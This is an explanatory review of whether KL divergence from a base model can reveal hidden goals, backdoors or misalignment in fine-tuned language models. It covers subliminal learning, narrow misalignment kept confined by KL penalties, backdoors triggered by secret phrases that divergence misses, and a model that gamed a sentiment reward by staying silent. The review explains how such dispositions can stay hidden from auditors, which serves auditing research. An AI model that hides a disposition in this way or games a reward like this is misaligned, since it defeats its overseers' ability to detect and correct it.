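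The way the score is calculated partly explains this. Suppose one model uses double dollar signs 99% of the time and the other uses them 1% of the time. The divergence is 4.5 nats and the two entropies add up to 0.11, so the score is about 40. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of recommending a purchase from 10% to 90%, and a single token determines the recommendation. The divergence is 1.76 nats and the entropies add up to 0.65, so the score is only 2.7. If the chance rises from 10% to 20%, the score is 0.05. The formula gives high scores to choices that each model makes consistently but differently, such as formatting conventions. Advice can usually be worded in many ways, which raises the entropy further.

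Comparing the two Gemini versions is not a fair test of whether the method could find a hidden goal, though, because nobody has established that there was one. The team's other methods also found mainly formatting differences, and a direct count confirmed these. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview version's answers, up from 0.7%, and typeset equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The experiment does show that selecting the largest divergences can still leave an auditor with a list of formatting habits.

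### How large is an ordinary divergence?

An auditor also needs to know which scores are normal. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, recorded the log probability that each of many public models gave to the same 10,000 texts, which averaged 972 bytes. To compare two models, they took the difference in log probability on each text, subtracted the average difference, and squared the result. Half the average of these squares approximates the KL divergence. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling, but if one model predicts every text better by the same amount, subtracting the average removes that difference.

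| Models compared | Median divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| The same small model trained from different random starting points | 0.12 |
| A fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 |
| A model before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 |
| A model before and after 4-bit compression | 0.49 |
| Two randomly chosen models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two randomly chosen models of any type | 2.2 |

A model's type here means its family, such as Llama 2 or Mistral. The median of 0.40 comes from comparing 66 fine-tuned models with their bases. It is less than half the distance between two random models from the same family, so a fine-tuned model usually stays recognisably close to its base.

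The median of 0.40 bits per byte is large in absolute terms, adding up to about 390 bits, or 270 nats, over a text of average length. Pinsker's inequality places no limit on how much behaviour can change once the divergence reaches 2 nats, so the typical score is compatible with nearly any change. Presumably almost none of the 66 fine-tuned models has a deliberately hidden goal, so ordinary training produces high scores. The scores also vary widely. Their mean is 1.5 bits per byte, nearly four times the median, so a suspect model could score several times the typical value without being unusual.

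Engineers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, and they hope its behaviour won't change. Kishino and colleagues nevertheless found that compression produced a median divergence as large as fine-tuning did. The two medians come from different sets of models, so they don't show that compression changes a model more than fine-tuning does. But an auditor who compares a compressed fine-tuned model with an uncompressed base could be measuring mostly the compression.

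The scale has limits for this purpose because its texts came from a general collection called the Pile, and none of the models wrote them. A model that behaves differently only in conversation could look close to its base on such texts. The team didn't examine how the values change with texts from other domains. To judge a particular score, an auditor would do better to compare it with the score of a matched control, a model trained the same way on comparable data but without the suspect behaviour.

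### The same lesson taught in two ways

Divergence also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions by a larger Qwen model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and the training rewarded correct answers. The supervised figures below are for the version trained on solutions without long written-out reasoning.

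| | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on mathematics test | 60.4% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| KL divergence from base on that test | | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| Score on instruction-following test | 69.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| KL divergence from base on that test | | 0.283 | 0.019 |

Both methods had the same aim, and the reinforcement-learning model came closer to it with less than a quarter of the divergence. On the instruction-following test, which was unrelated to the training, the supervised model's divergence was 15 times as high, and it had become much worse at following instructions. An auditor who ranked the two models by divergence would have suspected the supervised one and found damage that nobody intended.

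Huan and colleagues also looked at which tokens had shifted when models were asked to write a resignation email to a boss, with the title in double angle brackets. In the reinforcement-learning model's answer, 14 tokens had changed rank, including the brackets and the word "formally". In a supervised model's answer, 158 had changed, including many instances of "Wait", as well as "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The supervised model was using the think-aloud style of its mathematics training to write an email.

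More training can also raise the divergence without any gain. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on short trivia questions, with no hidden behaviour in the data. They measured the divergence on questions that the original models could already answer reliably. As they added training examples, the divergence fell at first and then rose sharply, especially if the examples concerned facts the model barely knew. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose, and some models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240.

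### Small changes with large effects

Not every fine-tuned model's divergence is mostly style. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two recipes and used a bounded relative of KL divergence to compare each trained model's next-token distributions with the base model's on difficult competition mathematics. Divergence was near zero at more than 98% of token positions under the stricter recipe, SimpleRL, and at more than 83% under the looser one, DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning, tested the same way, spread changes across far more of the text.

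They then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. The base model wrote a solution, but wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly, the next token came from the trained model. After a set number of these substitutions, the base model finished alone. With SimpleRL, substituting about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy on one set of problems from 8% to more than 25%, matching the trained model. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to around 8%. The DAPO-trained model was much better, and the base model needed about 280 substitutions, or 8% of the text, to match its accuracy of more than 44%.

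The base-rank method would miss many of these changes. At the positions with high divergence, the trained model's first choice was already among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL, so Lin and colleagues would have classed most of these positions as unshifted or marginal. The substituted tokens were also mostly plausible, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. They still determined whether the model solved the problem, because each chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues from.

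Words that seem merely stylistic can therefore have practical consequences. *Oops, Wait* (2026) looked for words whose probability correlates with correct or incorrect reasoning. The words differed across three models trained differently from the same Qwen base, but were similar across models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. This correlation doesn't prove that writing "Wait" helps a model to reason. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the wider debate. It accepts that much of what turns a raw text predictor into an assistant is superficial, but argues that the ability to reason may be less so.

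An auditor also cannot use a list of style words to identify which divergences are only stylistic. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" is among the most frequent tokens at positions of high divergence, yet the two models hardly differ at the vast majority of its occurrences. The auditor needs to know whether the model's choice at a given point in the text concerns phrasing or the outcome for the user, and cannot determine this from the word or the size of the divergence.

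## How can a model with a hidden disposition stay close to its base?

A divergence score can also mislead by being low for a model that does have a hidden disposition. In the earlier example, a model that inserts a security flaw on one prompt in 10,000 diverged from its base by only about 0.001 nats. The score is low partly because the behaviour is rare, and rare behaviour is a problem for any method that relies on sampled text.

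### Rare behaviour and sample size

Suppose an auditor tests that model on 1,000 random prompts. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 30,000 prompts. If none of the 1,000 prompts brings out the behaviour, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of prompts would. At 0.3%, a model that answers a million prompts a day would show the behaviour 3,000 times.

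Safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. They write the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in n prompts as

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i, meaning the probability that a single sampled answer to that prompt shows the behaviour.

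One model might always misbehave on one prompt in 10,000, while another misbehaves on every prompt with a probability of one in 10,000. An auditor who samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts has the same 9.5% chance of catching each model. Sampling ten answers to each prompt raises the chance to 63% for the second model but leaves it at 9.5% for the first, because the first never misbehaves on prompts without the trigger.

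Elicitation probabilities can also be used to forecast some risks beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues generated many prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous substances, and measured how likely each was to succeed. They converted each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the team fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. From 900 prompts they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method requires knowing which behaviour to measure and having test prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. If a behaviour appears abruptly with a trigger that no test prompt resembles, the ten highest scores will not reflect it.

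Even a known behaviour takes a lot of computation to study if it is rare, since finding one example of a behaviour with probability p takes 1/p samples on average. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million answers from a small Qwen model for each of 20 prompts, a billion in total. This gives about 500 examples per prompt of a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000. They chose behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They then looked for ways to produce examples like the model's own with less computation, but no method achieved both aims. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computation but produced unrealistic examples. Fine-tuning a copy on genuine examples produced better ones, but only after about a million model runs.

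### A behaviour confined to one subject

A disposition can also appear often in some situations and never in others, like the Gemma model's assumption that its user is female. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to have a disposition confined in this way. They wanted to understand why training on a narrow set of harmful examples so often makes a model misbehave in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

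The team fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of questions unrelated to medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not confine the problem to medicine. When the team added enough to remove the misaligned answers outside medicine, the rate of bad medical advice also fell below 5%.

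The team succeeded by adding a KL penalty. While the model learned from the medical examples, the penalty discouraged it from diverging from the original chat model on questions about other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The narrow model's KL divergence from the original was about half that of the generally misaligned model, even on medical questions, where both models gave bad advice. An auditor who ranked the two by divergence would be less suspicious of the one whose misbehaviour is harder to find. An audit with no medical questions would compare the narrow model with the original only where the penalty had kept them alike.

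When the team removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical examples, the model became generally misaligned again. Comparing the general and narrow models suggests why. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the model's weights. It was also more stable, because adding random noise to the weight changes raised its loss more slowly.

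It may seem odd that a generally misaligned model should be better at predicting bad medical advice than a specialist. The researchers have suggested an explanation that they had not yet tested. A narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical, and any failure to do so is costly. Suppose it gives a harmful word a probability of 60% when it recognises the subject, which it does 95% of the time, and 0.1% otherwise. Its average loss on that word is

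0.95 × ln(1/0.6) + 0.05 × ln(1/0.001) ≈ 0.83

A model that gives the word a probability of 50% in every context has a loss of only 0.69. It does slightly worse most of the time but avoids the large losses from the remaining 5% of cases. One objection is that language models can easily tell when a question is medical, so such failures should be rare.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for alternatives to the general solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that behaved better on broad questions while fitting the training data equally well. Soligo and colleagues found that differently trained models converge on the same internal representation of general misalignment, but *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of the effect and describes it as more brittle than earlier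 work implied.

These results are partly reassuring for auditors. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, the confined disposition appeared only when something in the training kept it confined, and accidental misalignment tended to spread to subjects where it is easier to notice. But good behaviour on general questions did not always mean that the general tendency was absent. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the team scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning.

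### When the trigger is in the sample

Researchers have also trained backdoored models, which misbehave when a trigger appears, to match their base on ordinary prompts. The divergence may not stand out even if the test prompts include the trigger. An experiment in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows one way this can happen. It used a model that other researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, in which case the model complied.

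Zhong and Raghunathan tested only this model, not its base. They computed the KL divergence between the model's distributions over the first token of its answer for different kinds of prompt. The distributions for harmful prompts with the phrase were much closer to those for ordinary harmless prompts than the distributions for harmful prompts without the phrase were. If the backdoor made the model behave unusually, harmful prompts with the phrase should have been far from the harmless ones.

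The model usually started refusals with "Sorry", but often started answers to both harmless requests and triggered harmful ones with "Sure". The largest divergence therefore came from refusals, which developers want, rather than from the backdoor. This test covered only the first token, so longer passages might give a different result.

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared fine-tuned models with their base models using internal activations instead of output. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the two models' activations and flagged the prompt if that distance exceeded that of 98% of ordinary prompts. This caught 97% of the triggered prompts in one backdoored model but only 12% in another. Across five models, it also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. Training had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger phrase,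 and a single distance couldn't distinguish the two changes.

### Traits passed on through ordinary-looking text

Training can also implant a preference without any visible example of it in the data. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

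1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, which tells it to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the number sequences without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

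The student often answers "cat". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but that it can transfer between different models if the teacher answers a wide enough range of questions.

The numbers do contain a trace of the preference, but it is spread thinly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures this trace with a preference gap, which is the log probability the teacher gives a sequence under the biased instruction minus the average log probability it gives that sequence under several neutral instructions. The gap can be positive or negative for a single sequence. Its average over the biased teacher's own output is the average KL divergence between the teacher's distribution under the biased instruction and its distribution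 under each neutral one. This average is therefore positive whenever the instruction changes the distribution at all.

Even a tiny average gap adds up over many sequences. If it were 0.01 nats per sequence, nobody could recognise the preference from one sequence, but 10,000 independent sequences would together contain 100 nats of evidence for it. The training results are consistent with this. Across two models and two traits, a single sequence's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the immediate effect of training on it. When the team sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with its student's movement towards the trait.

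The trace appears to be concentrated at a few points within the sequences. According to Feng and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found it in "divergence tokens", rare positions where teachers with different biases would continue the same sequence differently. The teachers would write the same thing everywhere else, so averaging over all positions would dilute the trace.

Some supposedly clean data still contains visible hints. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and filters remove any answer that refers to the teacher's preference. For a teacher that favours Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they had a different language model filter the data, students with a very small adapter were about half as likely to name Catholicism.

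### Smaller updates and stronger transfer

Feng and colleagues found that limiting how much fine-tuning can change a model, which is known as regularisation, can strengthen such side effects, although developers might expect it to prevent them. They used different methods to train student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal in 3% of its answers, compared with 87% for a student trained with a rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable change to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions that change can take, so rank 1 is the tightest limit.

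Penalties on the size of the weight changes had a similar effect. A student with a rank-128 adapter, trained on 10,000 sequences, named cats in about 0% of its answers without a penalty and in 78% to 80% with one. More data also strengthened the transfer. When trained on 500,000 different sequences, even students whose weights could all change acquired the preference.

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions. A student can fit the numbers by memorising them, which takes many small adjustments, or by adopting the teacher's preference, which may take only one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with experiments in which a single direction in the model's internal activity was enough to induce the trait, and removing that direction eliminated nearly all of the effect. More complicated traits may need higher ranks. Feng and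 colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model answer in French if a question contains a woman's name. Students learned this from number sequences too, but they learned it best with ranks of 3 to 8. They gave almost no French answers to questions without a woman's name.

A low rank or a weight penalty limits the change to the model's weights, but a small change in weights can still alter the output a great deal, so evidence from these limits doesn't yet show that a hidden preference can coexist with a low divergence score. An experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO) is more relevant to the score. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and a setting called β controls the strength of a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Feng and colleagues selected pairs from existing preference data for which an instruction to love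 owls made a model favour the preferred answer more. When they made the penalty four times as strong, students of every adapter size acquired more of the preference for owls. When they instead halved the penalty, the students barely acquired the preference. But β sets the strength of the penalty and doesn't measure divergence, so the result doesn't establish how far the finished models were from their starting point.

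How easily an auditor would notice such a preference depends on the test. Feng and colleagues' student models sometimes mentioned their trained animal when asked for a short story or a description of a perfect weekend. Many gave "Qwen", the model's own name, as their favourite animal but still mentioned the trained animal in everyday answers. The probability of the animal's name as the next word also rose before the name began to appear in sampled answers, so an auditor who can read probabilities might detect the change earlier than one who only reads text.

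*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect also weakens or disappears if the student is tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. The paper claims that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter method described above. Feng and colleagues dispute this claim because, in their experiments, students without adapters also acquired the preference when they had enough data. They attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one learning rate for adapters of every size.

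### Extreme rewards at almost no divergence

Two mathematical results concern what a model can do while its KL divergence from the base stays low. When developers train a language model with a reward model, they often reduce the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, hoping to keep the language model's output close to text on which the reward model is accurate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any target M, however high, and any positive limit ε, however small, there is a model whose average reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the base model is below ε. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that the rewards of the base model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without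 limit as x increases, for every positive t.

The proof slightly raises the probability of very rare, very highly rewarded answers. Suppose the base model's chance of earning a reward above x is 1/x². To add at least 10 to its average reward, a model could give an answer worth more than 1,000 one time in 100. The base does this one time in a million, so the divergence is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or 0.09 nats. If the model instead gave an answer worth more than a million one time in 100,000, the divergence would fall to about 0.00016 nats, and nearly all its answers would be like the base's. If rewards above x had a probability of e^(−x), which is not heavy-tailed, the same method would produce a divergence of about 10 nats however extreme the answers were.

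Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the base model's. Weakening the KL penalty leads to ever better answers if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. The true value and the error probably aren't independent in practice.

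The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence, and a reward with an upper limit would prevent the problem. They examined two open reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed. If a model gave the best answer they found with an automated search 1% of the time, its divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

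### Unfamiliar situations

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without extreme rewards. The base model in the paper has learned to imitate trusted people. In a situation unlike anything in its training data, the data doesn't determine what those people would do, so the base model has to give some probability to actions they would never take. A model trained for reward can then take those actions without much divergence from the base.

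Their theorem assumes an ideal base model, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data and more weight to those with shorter programs. It also assumes that an unprecedented event occurs. From then on, some policy can earn nearly the highest reward achievable according to the base model, while its total KL divergence from the base model stays below a limit. Apart from a change of units, this limit is a small constant plus the lengths of three programs. One computes the reward, one recognises the event, and one computes a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy should get. The limit doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how well the trusted people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and it does so extremely slowly.

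The base model gives some weight to the hypothesis that people will behave as before until the event and then do something else. If this exception adds 20 bits to the program, the hypothesis keeps at least about one millionth of the total weight. A model that behaves as this hypothesis predicts therefore diverges from the base by at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over the rest of its operation.

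Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which the original Mixtral wrote. They capped the trained model's KL divergence from the original at 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. The trained model learned to say nothing, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. That was apparently more than it would have earned on average by talking.

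Most of the divergence came at the beginning. After a few silent turns, the original Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A budget of 20 nats averages less than 0.08 nats per token over the whole conversation. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower still, but silences were as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

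Anyone reading these conversations would notice the silence, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate a hidden goal. The theorem's ideal base model is also unrealistic. Cohen and colleagues regard their experiment as support for parts of the argument, not as a direct test of the theorem.

They also point out that a low divergence from an imitator doesn't imply a low divergence from the people it imitates. Suppose those people never take some harmful action, but the base model takes it once in 1,000 conversations. A fine-tuned model that behaves exactly like the base has zero divergence from the base but infinite divergence from the people, so comparing it with the base cannot reveal the fault that both models share.

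### KL penalties as a defence

Staying close to the base still has some value. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on four sets of harmful examples, with and without a KL penalty. A language model then judged the answers to general questions and to new questions on the subject of the training.

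| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | With penalty | Misaligned on the trained subject, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment in every case, although each figure comes from a single training run. It was less effective on the subject a model was trained on. The model with medical training still gave misaligned answers to more than a third of medical questions. The penalty would make a model much safer for most users, but an auditor who asked only general questions would be less likely to find the remaining misalignment.

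Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the harmful training examples, so it directly penalised the narrow behaviour. Soligo and colleagues applied theirs to text on other subjects, and their model kept giving bad medical advice. A KL penalty therefore restrains a model mainly on the kind of text developers apply it to.

The penalty also restrains harmless changes. In one test, the model had to learn arithmetic in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings. It solved 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did not reduce the model's score on questions in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of, so how much the penalty hinders learning depends on the task. Overall, Kaczér and colleagues got better results by mixing a small amount of carefully selected good data into the training.

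KL penalties worked against emergent misalignment, but in the subliminal learning experiments regularisation made the hidden preference stronger. Feng and colleagues note this contrast and leave open what determines whether regularisation suppresses an unwanted trait or amplifies it.

A narrower penalty reduced subliminal learning. Liu and colleagues used a student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers to estimate how far it had moved towards a particular trait during training, and penalised only movement outside a small range. The student could still change freely in other respects. When the teacher had a malicious system prompt, the penalty reduced the student's rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. But the researchers knew which trait the teacher had and used its system prompt to set up the measurement, which an auditor looking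 for an unknown goal could not do.

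## Does a different divergence measure solve the problem?

An auditor who finds that formatting differences dominate the KL divergence may hope that another measure will work better. Any such measure requires choosing both a formula for comparing two sets of probabilities and a way to represent text as the outcomes being compared. These outcomes may be whole responses, single words, or groups of responses that a program treats as alike. Researchers often change both the formula and the representation at once, so they can easily credit the formula with an improvement that came from the representation.

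### The same example under other formulas

The earlier example provides a simple test of other divergence measures. The formatting habit, bullet-point use, rose from 10% to 90%. The rare harm, a security flaw, rose from a one-in-a-million probability to 99% on one prompt in 10,000. In the table, p is the fine-tuned model's probability for a response and q is the base model's.

| Measure | Formula | Formatting habit | Rare harm |
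|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of ln(p/q) over the fine-tuned model's text | 1.76 | 0.00136 |
| Reverse KL | average of ln(q/p) over the base model's text | 1.76 | 0.00046 |
| Jensen–Shannon | average of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2 | 0.37 | 0.000067 |
| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q | 0.8 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum log ratio | largest ln(p/q) for any response to any prompt | 2.2 | 13.8 |

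The first four measures are averages over prompts, and all of them score the formatting habit far above the rare harm. The gap is smallest for plain KL, which scores the habit about 1,300 times as high as the harm, compared with 3,800 times for reverse KL, 5,500 for Jensen–Shannon and 8,000 for total variation.

Jensen–Shannon and total variation do so badly because they cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) and 1, respectively. The harm scores 0.67 and 0.99 on the trigger prompt, so no behaviour on that prompt could score much higher. Averaging over 10,000 prompts then reduces these scores to almost nothing.

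The limits do have a practical advantage. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, so any text containing one has a probability of zero. If an auditor runs the base model with such a setting and the fine-tuned model writes a discarded token, the KL divergence is infinite, even if the token is harmless. Jensen–Shannon stays finite because the mixture m includes half of each model's probability.

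Reverse KL is useful for finding omissions. Suppose the base model recommends a doctor in 50% of its answers to health questions and the fine-tuned model does so in 1%. The KL divergence is 0.64 nats. The reverse KL is higher, at 1.61 nats, because it averages over the base model's answers, including the kind that the fine-tuned model has almost stopped writing. Computing both therefore gives a rough idea of whether a model has gained or lost behaviours.

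Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, separate the two directions in this way to compare generated text with human text. They fit a compression program to each collection and count the extra bits it needs to encode the other. For one model, the generated text needed 0.050 extra bits per byte and the human text needed 0.181. They conclude that the model writes realistic text but misses some of the variety of human writing. The program uses at most the previous two and a half characters, so it compares spelling and short letter patterns and cannot detect a change in advice.

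### The largest ratio

The maximum log ratio is the only measure in the table that ranks the harm first. It doesn't average over prompts or responses, so the harmful act's rarity doesn't lower its score. This also makes the measure hard to estimate. An average stabilizes as the sample grows, but a maximum may depend on a single response that the auditor never sees. If the sample misses the trigger, the estimate for this example is 2.2, from the bullet points alone. A larger sample can only raise the estimate, and the auditor can't tell how far it is below the true maximum.

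The measure also gives high scores to harmless outputs that the base model rarely produces. Suppose the fine-tuned model ends 99% of its replies with the name of a new product, which the base model would write once in a billion replies. The log ratio is 20.7, well above the 13.8 for the security flaw. Long answers can also score high because log ratios add up over tokens. If the fine-tuned model makes each token of a 500-token answer 3% more probable, the whole answer has a log ratio of 14.8, which is also higher than the flaw's.

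### Shifting the weight towards rare words

Researchers who compare large collections of text have studied a less extreme option. Word frequencies are very uneven, with a few words such as "the" making up much of any text and a huge number of words appearing only once or twice. Martin Gerlach, Francesc Font-Clos and Eduardo Altmann (2016), in *Similarity of Symbol Frequency Distributions with Heavy Tails*, examine a family of measures with an adjustable parameter, α. They start from a generalised entropy,

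H(p) = (Σ pᵢ^α − 1) / (1 − α)

where pᵢ is the frequency of word i. The divergence between two texts is the entropy of their even mixture minus the average of their separate entropies. As α approaches 1, this becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A larger α gives more weight to common words, and a smaller α gives more weight to rare ones.

The same formula works for behaviours instead of words. Across all prompts, the rate of the security flaw rises from one in a million answers to one in 10,000.

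| α | Formatting habit | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.000000005 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.000032 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

When α falls to 0.01, the rare harm outranks the formatting habit. (The value for α = 1 differs from the Jensen–Shannon figure in the first table because this calculation pools the answers before comparing them.) An auditor can therefore give rare changes as much weight as they like, but only if the sample is large enough to estimate the rates.

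Gerlach and colleagues worked out how quickly the errors shrink for distributions as uneven as word frequencies. For small values of α, including α = 1, the errors fall more slowly than in proportion to the sample size. They fall at the usual rate only when α is above a threshold between 1 and 2. In their study of two centuries of English, α = 2 gave the most robust results, but it is also the setting in the table that is least sensitive to the harm. A sample of 5,000 answers from the fine-tuned model has only a 39% chance of containing the flaw at all. With a small α, the score would mostly reflect rare words that happened to appear in one sample but not the other.

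The formulas so far use only the two models' probabilities for each outcome, so adjusting them can give rare changes more weight than common ones but cannot take harm into account. If a harmless figure of speech rose from one answer in a million to one in 10,000, it would get the same score as the security flaw for every value of α.

### Measures that need a distance between texts

Two other popular measures use more than the probabilities. One is the Wasserstein distance, also called the optimal transport distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between texts. Moving probability takes more work the further apart the texts are, so someone has to define the distance between any two texts.

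In the running example, suppose the distance between a bulleted and a plain answer is 1, and the distance between a flawed and a sound program is D. If the two distances are additive, the formatting habit contributes 0.8 to the Wasserstein distance and the security flaw contributes about 0.0001 × D. The flaw therefore ranks first only if D is greater than about 8,000, which requires the auditor to have already decided that a flaw matters about 8,000 times as much as a bullet point.

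Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar any two texts are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two texts from the fine-tuned model, plus the average similarity between two texts from the base model, minus twice the average similarity between a text from each. If the kernel is 1 when two answers both show or both lack some behaviour, and 0 otherwise, the MMD is √2 times the change in that behaviour's rate. This gives 1.13 for the bullet points and 0.00014 for the flaw, the same ratio as total variation.

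Nobody can write down a distance for every pair of possible answers, so researchers use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure distances between the embeddings. Whether the score reflects tone, subject or advice then depends on which of these most affects the embedding.

### MAUVE and its clusters

The best-known measure of this kind is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed to compare machine-written text with human text. An auditor could put the base model's answers in place of the human text. The procedure has five steps:

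1. Collect a large sample of texts from each source. The original experiments used 5,000.
2. Run each text through a language model, usually GPT-2 Large, and keep the model's internal activity at the last token as the embedding.
3. Pool the embeddings from both sources and sort them into clusters of similar ones, typically 500.
4. Count the share of each source's texts that falls into each cluster.
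5. Compare the two lists of shares.

In the last step, MAUVE mixes the two lists in every possible proportion and computes the KL divergence of each list from each mixture. One divergence reflects text that the machine writes but people would not, and the other reflects text that people write but the machine would not. MAUVE converts the divergences to values between 0 and 1 and plots one against the other. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and it equals 1 if the two lists are identical. Unlike a divergence, the score is higher for more similar texts.

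The clusters work like the labels in the chain rule for KL divergence, except that a program has chosen them. Pimentel and colleagues write the relationship as

KL(responses) = KL(clusters) + KL(responses within clusters)

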